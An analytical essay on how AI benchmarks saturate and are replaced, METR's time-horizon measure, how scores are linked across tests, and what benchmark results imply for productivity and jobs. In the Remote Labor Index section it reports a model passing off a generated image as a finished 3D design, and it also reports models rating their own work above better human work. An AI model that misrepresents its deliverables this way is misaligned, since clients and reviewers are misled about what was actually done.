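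Unlike the AI effect, which is a claim about people, Shipper's argument is about tests and would hold even if everyone judged machines fairly. But his readiness to write a new test whenever models pass the old one invites suspicion. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge calls the constant invention of new tests a coping mechanism, though a useful one, and says reality is the only benchmark left.

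One way to tell a fair new test from a moved goalpost is to check whether anyone described the new test before models passed the old one. In May 2026, when the best score on his coding benchmark was still 62, Shipper listed the decisions that the next version would cover, and models can now try to meet that standard.

He can't do the same for the framer. He writes that contact with the whole situation sets people apart, and that anyone who starts to list what the situation contains has already made another frame. He also says that models can improve at anything concrete enough to point at. By his account, then, models could in time learn any ability that someone can specify, and the only advantage sure to remain with people is one that nobody can describe or test.

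## How a solved benchmark is replaced, and what the replacement costs

Shipper calls it trivial to write a new test on which the best models score close to zero. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI agrees that there is plenty left to test, but he considers the familiar recipe for a test obsolete. As he described it in Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2026, the questions were text only, the answers were easy to grade, an expert could finish a task in several hours, and experts did better than AI. Burnham says test-makers must now give up at least one of these four features.

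### Ways to make a test hard again

Adding images is the change that takes the least work. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting visual test in a week, and the test with the IKEA manual came out of a staff retreat. But visual tests can also be solved quickly. Burnham tentatively counts ARC-AGI and other game-based tests as visual, and with the more generous harness, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months.

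Longer tasks have a mixed record. Early versions filled a model's input with data and tested whether it could keep track of everything. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80% on one of these, GraphWalks, where earlier models had scored less than 40%. MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds an existing program, can grow much further. Tom Adamczewski designed it so that the same setup could handle programs ranging from ten lines to the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel. Models had not finished the largest tasks they were given in runs of up to about a billion tokens, but Adamczewski told Epoch AI's podcast that his best guess was that they would with more tokens.

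A test-maker can also leave the model to find the relevant information. Artificial Analysis did this in AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that would last several weeks. The model has to work from thousands of scattered files, including Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every grading criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

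The 3% headline score amounts to about three of the 91 tasks, and it depends heavily on the rule that a model must meet every criterion. A model that met each of 30 independent criteria 89% of the time would meet all 30 on only 3% of its attempts, so a small improvement on each criterion could raise the score a great deal. Some failures were larger, though, and no model met even half the criteria on 31 of the tasks.

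Another option is to test more specialized work, as GDPx does. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in November 2026, while the last published high on GDPval was 84.9%.

For work that a program can't grade, Burnham suggests using people who already judge such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Conference paper prizes, law reviews and short-story contests could offer similar tests. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own staff to judge them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these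 are closer to the judgement Shipper has in mind, but they depend on the taste of a few graders.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is still easy to grade, but it no longer relies on tasks that humans do better than AI, because its problems were unsolved when they were chosen. Suitable problems are scarce because they must be interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program. A percentage score means little, since nobody knows how many of the problems are within reach, so Burnham treats each one as a case study. Once a solution is published, the problem is a less reliable test of later models, which may have seen the solution in training.

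Optimization tasks avoid some of these difficulties. PostTrainBench, for example, tests how well AI systems can improve other models through further training, and the test need not end when a model matches the human baseline. The best result when Burnham wrote was 51.1%.

Google's Humanity's First Exam tests consistency, which isn't on Burnham's list, using questions that are easy for people. The best models answer 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but average 86% when they have to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would not lower its score. The drop suggests that many errors instead vary from one try or variant to the next. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

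Burnham doubts that stray errors on easy questions matter much in practice. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one school arithmetic problem wrong, and some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Burnham suspects that models would catch most such mistakes during a larger task. That may be true when they have a chance to notice the mistake, but it is less reassuring for a company that uses a model on 10,000 separate forms, gets 300 of them wrong and can't tell which ones.

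All this supports Shipper's claim that people can keep finding tests on which models do badly, but it doesn't show that finding them is "trivial", except for tests that few people would care about. A good replacement has to be hard for models, manageable for people, relevant to something useful and possible to grade. Burnham recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero, and says it now takes more cleverness.

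### METR's time horizon

METR built a test with a much wider range of difficulty, from questions that take people a few seconds to projects that take more than a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the test's main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

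METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

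A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's reliability varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

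By February 2026, METR's test was running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and the model solved some of the hardest. It failed too few of them to put much of an upper limit on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

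The interval spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. Horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, so the uncertainty about this model equaled roughly two years of progress. METR had already enlarged its task set in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

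Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that plenty of room remains on the same tasks if models have to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. On the curve, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours would have a 95% horizon of about 38 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure the 99% horizon accurately.

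Marcus is right that employers care about reliability, and a stricter standard could keep the old tasks useful for ranking models. But that standard is less useful for judging danger. A model that fails half its attempts at a week-long cyberattack could still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again.

METR released results on harder tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

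Harder tasks can't fix every weakness of the measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and almost entirely about software, and models do worse on messier tasks or when people judge the whole result. The people who provide the times also start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the project would probably be faster.

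The human times are uncertain even for the tasks METR chose. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed these times to include failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

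The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, the human times for those tasks would be too short and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data.

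### Whether spending can keep pace

AI developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it fails at tasks a dangerous model could do. A benchmark can support that argument only while models fail it. Some safety researchers worry that the field is running out of tests that can show an upper limit on what AI can do, because each new one costs more and stays useful for less time.

Human baselines are a large part of the cost of a replacement benchmark. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 16,000 hours and cost $800,000, or $2.4 million at $150 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. By comparison, one run of Claude Fable 5 through all of AA-Briefcase costs about $2,800,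 or just over $31 a task.

If tasks have to get longer as fast as models' horizons do, the cost of human time grows at the same rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that cost would be about ten times higher after a year.

Burnham and Adamczewski responded to this worry on Epoch AI's podcast. Adamczewski expects good tests to become more valuable as they become more expensive, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. A team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. Burnham also finds the recent wave of saturation less alarming because similar waves came with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and people found harder tests each time.

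Time may be a tighter limit than money. At the November rate, horizons would grow about threefold in the six months a team might need to build a test. Burnham recommends publishing small samples of hard tasks first and changing course if models solve them. Adamczewski points out that a larger team can write many tasks in parallel, and that three engineers would have built MirrorCode much faster than one did. He guesses that AI tools roughly double his own speed, but adds that people are bad at estimating this.

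AI tools can't shorten the human baseline in the same way, because it measures how long people take without them. Several people can work at once, but a 160-hour task still takes each of them four weeks full-time.

In its reply, Epoch AI argues convincingly that benchmarks will remain informative. Burnham says that if you spend half a day trying to get AI to do a task you need and it can't, you have the makings of a benchmark. People learn something new even from a test that models pass on the day it comes out. But neither point restores an upper limit on what models can do. A safety argument has to rest on failures at the dangerous task itself, because a model that fails to plan an office move might still be able to break into a bank.

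Some new tests come from companies that also sell training data, such as Scale AI. These companies can use the same experts to write both an exam and the practice material for it, so the next exam may stop being informative sooner even if nobody leaks a question.

### What a switch does to a trend line

When a new benchmark replaces an old one, the best score can fall from 85% to 12% without any model getting worse. Readers are unlikely to misread this drop if the two tests appear on separate charts, but its cause is harder to see in an average of several tests. A model that scores 95% on one test and 85% on another averages 90%. Replacing the first test with one on which the model scores 15% lowers the average to 50%.

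The safest remedy is to run older models on the new test. METR (2026) did this for models from 2023 onwards when it enlarged its task set in January, but kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined trend line had the same 196-day doubling time as the original. This is reassuring about the long-run trend, though both lines used the same estimates for the three oldest models.

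METR's later results show how a trend can mislead without such a comparison. In May 2026, its chart put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours on the harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, but joining these two points gives about eight months, which could suggest that progress had slowed sharply. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the old tasks measured horizons unreliably near their limit, or that the new ones are harder for models than their length suggests.

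The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this problem for many benchmarks at once. It uses Ho and colleagues' method of placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Models that took both an old test and a new one provide the link. Suppose both tests have a steepness of 1, and three models score as follows:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

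A score of 73% on the old test puts model A one unit above the test's difficulty, and a score of 95% puts model B three units above it. On the new test, A is three units below the difficulty and B is one unit below. Both results imply that the new test is four units harder. Model C is one unit above the new test's difficulty, which puts it four units above A, although C never took the old test.

This works only if both tests measure the same ability. If the old one consists of trivia questions and the new one of programming tasks, "four units harder" has no clear meaning. A model trained mainly for programming would also look more able on the new test than on the old one. The index reduces this problem by using many tests, but if most of them cover coding and mathematics, it mostly measures those.

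The models in the middle must also have scores that reflect the same ability on both tests. Suppose B's ability is really only two units above the old test's difficulty, but leaked questions raised its score on that test from 88% to 95%. If we judged by B alone, the new test would look four units harder than the old one when it is three. Every later model that takes only the new test would then be rated one unit too high, even if it had never seen a leaked question.

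A link is also weak when the shared models score near the top of one test and the bottom of the other. At a steepness of 1, a score of 5% puts a model three units below the test, while 2% puts it four units below. An error of three percentage points would shift the new test by a whole unit, or almost two years of progress at the average rate that Ho and colleagues found. The best time to introduce a replacement is while the old test still separates models, usually before anyone feels a need for it.

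The same model can look different on different scales. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview, which seemed to break METR's chart, was close to the trend on Epoch's index. METR's tasks are mostly about software, where that model was especially strong, while the index is broader. This difference also makes converting an index score into a time horizon risky. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such conversions greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google.

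### The units on the vertical axis

Even a perfect link between tests would not establish what one unit of ability means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. People would need a capability scale with the same property to call a new model a big leap or to say that AI is improving exponentially, and Lewis thinks they don't have one.

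The mathematics supports this. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a model of ability C passes an item of difficulty D with a probability that depends on a(C − D). Now replace C with X = eᶜ and D with Y = eᴰ. The same curve becomes:

p = Xᵃ / (Xᵃ + Yᵃ)

This version predicts the same scores for every model on every test. But the best models' ability rose linearly on the first scale, by about 0.55 units a year, and exponentially on the second, multiplying by about 1.7 each year. Because the predicted scores are identical, the choice of scale has to rest on other reasons, such as convenience or a link to something outside the tests.

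Hours of human work are easier to interpret than units of ability, which is part of the appeal of METR's chart. But they measure how long a task takes people, and a model's capability has to be inferred from that. Lee calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because they took people about three hours instead of two seconds. That doesn't mean GPT-5 was 5,400 times as capable, since doubling a task's length may require new skills when it goes from one hour to two, but mostly more of the same skills when it goes from 100 hours to 200.

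The choice of scale matters for a widely discussed 2026 claim. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for statistical noise but not for the possibility that a point on the index was easier to gain in 2026 than in 2024. METR warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

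An acceleration in AI capabilities is more believable when it appears on several measures built in different ways. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models no access to external tools, but the data for that test were too limited to rule one out. The acceleration therefore looks real for the kinds of work developers targeted and uncertain elsewhere.

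One proposal for avoiding the problem is to measure in dollars. METR's "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and the person is above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The unit keeps the same meaning across that range, but the result covers only one project, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

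OpenAI proposed perplexity in November. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It needs no exam questions and has no human baseline to pass. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz objects that it covers only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into different pieces. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and can do far more.

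Some comparisons don't depend on a test's units. If one company's model reaches a certain score in March and another's reaches it in September, the second company is six months behind on that test, however the vertical axis is stretched. Which model ranks higher doesn't depend on the units either. But claims about how much better a model is, or whether progress has sped up, are justified only if there is reason to think the units stay the same size.

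## From test scores to economic capability: what the evidence shows

On GDPval, graders judged GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a human expert's 84.9% of the time. In July 2026, the same model reached that standard on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance jobs. Both tests use human judges and count a tie as a success. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work in each test. Neither score measures how much more a company would produce by using the model.

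### From a task to the economy

A high score leads to more economic output only if several other things are also true:

1. The model does as well on real tasks as on the test's versions of them. Leaked answers, a faulty grader or a request that already contains the hard decisions can make this false.
2. Such tasks take up a large part of somebody's job.
3. Checking and repairing the model's work takes less time than the model saves.
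4. The rest of the organization can use the extra work. If an analyst writes three reports a week instead of one, and the same manager has to approve them all, the reports may just sit in a queue.
5. Customers want more of the product, or the company has something else useful to do with the time.

A large gain on some tasks becomes a smaller gain across a whole job. Suppose that tasks like those in GDPval take up 40% of an accountant's week, and that AI makes them 2.3 times as fast. A week's work then takes 77% as long, so the accountant can do about 29% more. If AI did those tasks instantly, the accountant could still do only 67% more.

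Patwardhan and colleagues offer GDPval as an early sign of what models could do, available before most companies have adopted them. They don't claim that a score measures economic effects, and they note that electricity and aeroplanes took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first.

### What is left after checking

The GDPval paper includes an estimate of how much time checking takes away. Experts reported that the public tasks took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster. But graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task, and Patwardhan and colleagues use this as the time an expert would need to review the model's work. In one of their scenarios, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the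 result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would take alone, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, w was 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than 404 minutes. GPT-5 was also 474 times cheaper than the expert before review, but only 1.18 times cheaper after it. GPT-4o was 327 times faster than experts on raw time, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made them slower overall.

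For GPT-5, the model's time and the review time together come to about 28% of the expert's time. If that share stays fixed, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (0.28 + 1 − w)

The model saves time only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. At a success rate of 85%, close to GPT-5.5's score, the expert works about 2.3 times as fast. Even at 100%, the speedup is limited to just over 3.5 times, because somebody still spends 109 minutes reading each deliverable.

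The paper defines w as the share of deliverables that graders rate better than the expert's. But the 39% it gives for GPT-5 nearly matches the model's win-or-tie rate of 38.8%, so w probably includes ties. It therefore seems fair to use GPT-5.5's score in the same formula.

The review time matters more than any other assumption:

| Review time | 39% success | 85% success | 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
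| 55 minutes | 1.3 times as fast | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 109 minutes | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 218 minutes | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Checking time could change in either direction. The graders were comparing at least two deliverables, and an expert who has only one to check might be quicker, especially with practice. But work from better models may be harder to check. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase, the test with thousands of scattered files, stronger models "fail more quietly" than weaker ones. A reviewer can spot a missing file at once but may have to redo half the analysis to notice that a figure in an email contradicts the spreadsheet.

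The time an expert takes is also uncertain. Another table in the GDPval paper gives an average of about 9.5 hours for the same tasks, rather than 404 minutes. With the longer average, running the model and reviewing its output would take 20% as long as the expert takes, and the speed-up at an 85% success rate would be 2.9-fold.

Some other assumptions make AI look worse than it is. The formula treats a failed draft as worthless, though graders called many of GPT-5's losing deliverables usable. If a failed draft saved the expert half the work of redoing the task, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to about 1.7. The formula also leaves out the review of human work, which many offices require.

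Some assumptions behind GPT-5's estimated speed-up make it look larger. GPT-5 failed more often on long tasks, so using the average expert time understates how long its failures take to redo. In another scenario, the expert keeps asking the model until it succeeds, which raises the speed-up to 1.39. This assumes that the model's chance of success stays the same after a failure, but a task it has just failed is probably one of the hard ones.

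The formula also assumes that the reviewer spots every failure and that a mistake has no consequences beyond the time spent redoing the task. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, or about one in 55 of all its deliverables. A company that skipped the review would save about $361 a task, or just under $20,000 over 55 tasks, so a single catastrophic mistake that cost more than this would wipe out the savings.

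Yet most of the possible gain comes from skipping the review. A perfect model makes the expert about 3.5 times as fast if someone checks its work, and about 90 times as fast if nobody does. To stop checking, a company needs to know that the model is reliable on the company's own tasks. Koyejo compares a benchmark that shows which model is better to a compass, and one that shows a model is ready for use to a certificate. Koyejo thinks people mostly don't yet know how to build a certificate for open-ended AI systems. A manager can use a GDPval score of 85%, or even 95%, to decide which model to try first, but it is a poor reason to stop checking the model's work.

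### Tests on real jobs

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete jobs that clients had paid people to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the 240 freelance projects come from 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours, and that clients paid over $140,000 for them. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated if a paying client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

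When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The newer models also ran in a better harness, in which a second agent criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out, so the rise is not due to the models alone.

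The low scores are partly due to the kind of work. Many of the projects involve 3D models, animation, audio or architecture, where an agent has to operate graphical software and look closely at the result. For one client who wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. GDPval has some tasks like these, but far more that involve ordinary documents and spreadsheets.

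The bathroom example also shows why checking is hard to automate. The AI worker produced a fake because it couldn't use the design software properly, and an AI judge with the same limitation is likely to miss it. The organizers built an AI judge that inspects the files as a client would, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier systems. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

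Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects acceptably, but a client who used it would save less than the full price of those projects, because the client would also have to pay for the failed attempts and for someone to find the acceptable work. The model had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the $580 a person charged on average. The real computing cost was lower, because the organizers set the limit so that most projects would finish within it.

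The models' success rate on the index did not fall as projects took people longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, so it can't predict which freelance projects a model will complete.

Epoch AI tested AI on work closer to an ordinary office job. It had earlier spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to get AI agents to do three of its own research tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a larger test of six models, which Epoch AI graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable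 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

Most of the weaknesses Hong describes would not show up on a test with a clear question. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a bad sign for companies that hope to have models check each other. But this evidence comes from one research group, which judged the models on work its own staff normally do and against its own standard, one that few contractors would meet on every task either.

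### Good enough to send, good enough to merge

Bankers were even harder to satisfy. BankerToolBench, from the company Handshake AI and McGill University, has 100 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, which take five hours on average. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that bankers considered none of the deliverables from nine models ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% a major rework, and they called 27% unusable.

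The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 83.0% on GDPval, but only 16% of its deliverables in this test were good enough for a banker to accept as a useful starting point. That fell to 13% when it had to succeed three times in a row. Each deliverable had to satisfy a checklist of about 150 items, and the model had to find its own data in company filings and market databases. Handshake AI supplies experts to AI developers, so it benefits when models appear to need more training. Still, 69% of the bankers said they would build on the AI's work, and junior bankers' first drafts also rarely go straight to clients, so the work could be useful even when it was not ready.

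In software projects, maintainers decide whether to accept each change to a program. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests, some of which are faulty. In March 2026, METR published a review in which four maintainers judged 296 AI-written fixes to three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this. The AI agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The result therefore shows that passing the tests was a generous standard, but not that today's agents would fail after a round of feedback.

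### More activity, fewer finished products

AI-generated work that looks finished can leave someone else to check it. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Forty percent said that in the previous month they had received "workslop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing. The survey's organizers estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per worker. That estimate relies on workers' own reports and leaves out any benefits, so it can't show whether AI helped these companies overall. But the survey does suggest that a worker who reports saving an hour may have added half an hour to a colleague's work.

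A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as it did without AI.

Some of the extra activity may have gone into better releases, and AI also makes it easy to try things and discard them. Review and testing could be delaying the rest. Downloads are a rough measure of value, since new software needs time to find users and a company's internal tools may never be downloaded. But if the added software were as useful as the old, downloads should eventually rise with releases. A 30% increase in releases is still a large effect for one kind of tool, though a forecast based on coding activity alone would have been several times too high.

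### Reasons to take the scores seriously

Benchmark scores are still not arbitrary, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This lets Epoch AI summarize many tests with a single index, which covers 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Leaked answers to one test could not produce a rise across dozens of tests.

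Training for many tests at once could make their scores rise together. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham suggested checking for this by keeping two hidden benchmarks, one for dull temporary office work and one for video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise together. Burnham added that even this check might fail if a developer happened to buy practice tasks that resembled one of the benchmarks.

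Better evidence comes from work that is hard to grade automatically, because developers can't train on it as easily. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges, and its best score rose sixfold in about nine months. In November 2026, METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, though its staff had a low opinion of the evaluations that models had designed. Scores on these tests are much lower than on GDPval, but they are also rising.

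Burnham also points to growing revenue from customers as a sign that benchmark progress indicated something real. Rising investment is similar evidence, though it partly reflects hopes about future models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Revenue is good evidence that customers expect to benefit, but it doesn't measure how much they produce as a result, since a company may pay for AI that its staff barely use, or get far more value than it pays for.

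Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski is less satisfied. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half the questions on GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than people saw when it did. He thinks such surprises have been systematic, perhaps because it is hard to fit the complexity of a long real-world project into any benchmark. He also thinks GDPval failed as a leading indicator of automation, since productivity statistics did not seem to reflect its scores.

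Burnham answers that people took GDPval's name too literally. He thinks its saturation should mean that people can hand self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work to AI, which fits his experience with written reports that would take him less than a day. His colleague Florian Brand compares such tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature. AI got good at both without replacing software engineers, who now spend much more of their time delegating and reviewing.

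Brand's comparison fits the evidence from paid work better than headlines that AI matches experts or fails at real jobs. When scores rise on many different tests, models have almost certainly become more useful, but the scores don't show how large the effect on output is. Differences between the leading models are also unreliable, as the 17-point gap between two models with nearly the same index score shows.

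### Does cheap work raise the demand for experts?

In an essay for Every, Dan Shipper predicts that delegating work to AI will create more work for experts. He argues that AI makes existing skills easy to obtain, so many more people use them. Because they all use similar models, the results look alike and lose their value. Customers then want something different, which takes an expert. Experts also have to handle the large volume of amateur work. For example, engineers review code written by the operations team, and designers fix thumbnails made by marketers.

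Shipper's company, with almost 30 people, automates whatever it can and still hires writers, editors and engineers. In one week in May 2026, its customer service agent took part in 65% of 202 conversations and closed 81 of them without a person. The human manager now spends less time on simple requests and more on difficult cases and on the system itself. One automation that makes slide decks contains 24 sets of instructions and 18 scripts, costs $62 in computing per deck, and needs engineers to maintain it.

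These are believable examples of new work, but Every would probably be hiring anyway during an AI boom. Shipper's example from outside the company is OpenClaw, an open-source agent project that had received 44,469 proposed code changes by mid-May 2026. Kubernetes, one of the most popular open-source projects, got 5,200 in all of 2022. The comparison shows how little effort it now takes to propose a change, but not how many of the changes anyone wanted or whether the project paid more experts to read them.

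Whether experts end up with more work depends on how much AI speeds up each task and how much demand grows. If AI makes an expert 2.3 times as fast at a task, demand for that kind of task has to rise to more than 2.3 times its previous level before the total hours of expert work increase. Extra review of other people's AI-written work would add to those hours. In the software study, releases grew by 30%, which is far too little on its own to increase total hours if AI made each release 2.3 times as fast to produce. The rise in coding activity is consistent with a lot of additional reviewing, but the figures don't separate people's hours from the agents'.

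Labour-market data from 2025 partly support Shipper's view of experienced workers but offer beginners very little reassurance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

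Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar split in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which follows 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. After early 2023, firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior workers relative to firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer of them. Senior employment at the adopters kept rising.

Shipper explicitly limits his claim to expert knowledge work, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't refute it. Steady or growing senior employment doesn't confirm his explanation either, because senior numbers were already rising at many of these firms, and keeping existing experts doesn't show that firms need more of them because AI has made their skills cheap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also reduced junior technology jobs at about the same time, and their effects are hard to separate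 out completely.

Other studies found almost no effect on employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots had not changed earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time. Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use them, such as teachers who now had to work out whether pupils had written their own homework. AI had made more work for these people, as Shipper predicts, but without any visible rise in what employers paid for it.

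In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which compares US occupations by how much of their work people were actually doing with AI. Unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 in the occupations with the most AI use, though they found tentative evidence that young people were finding jobs in those occupations less often.

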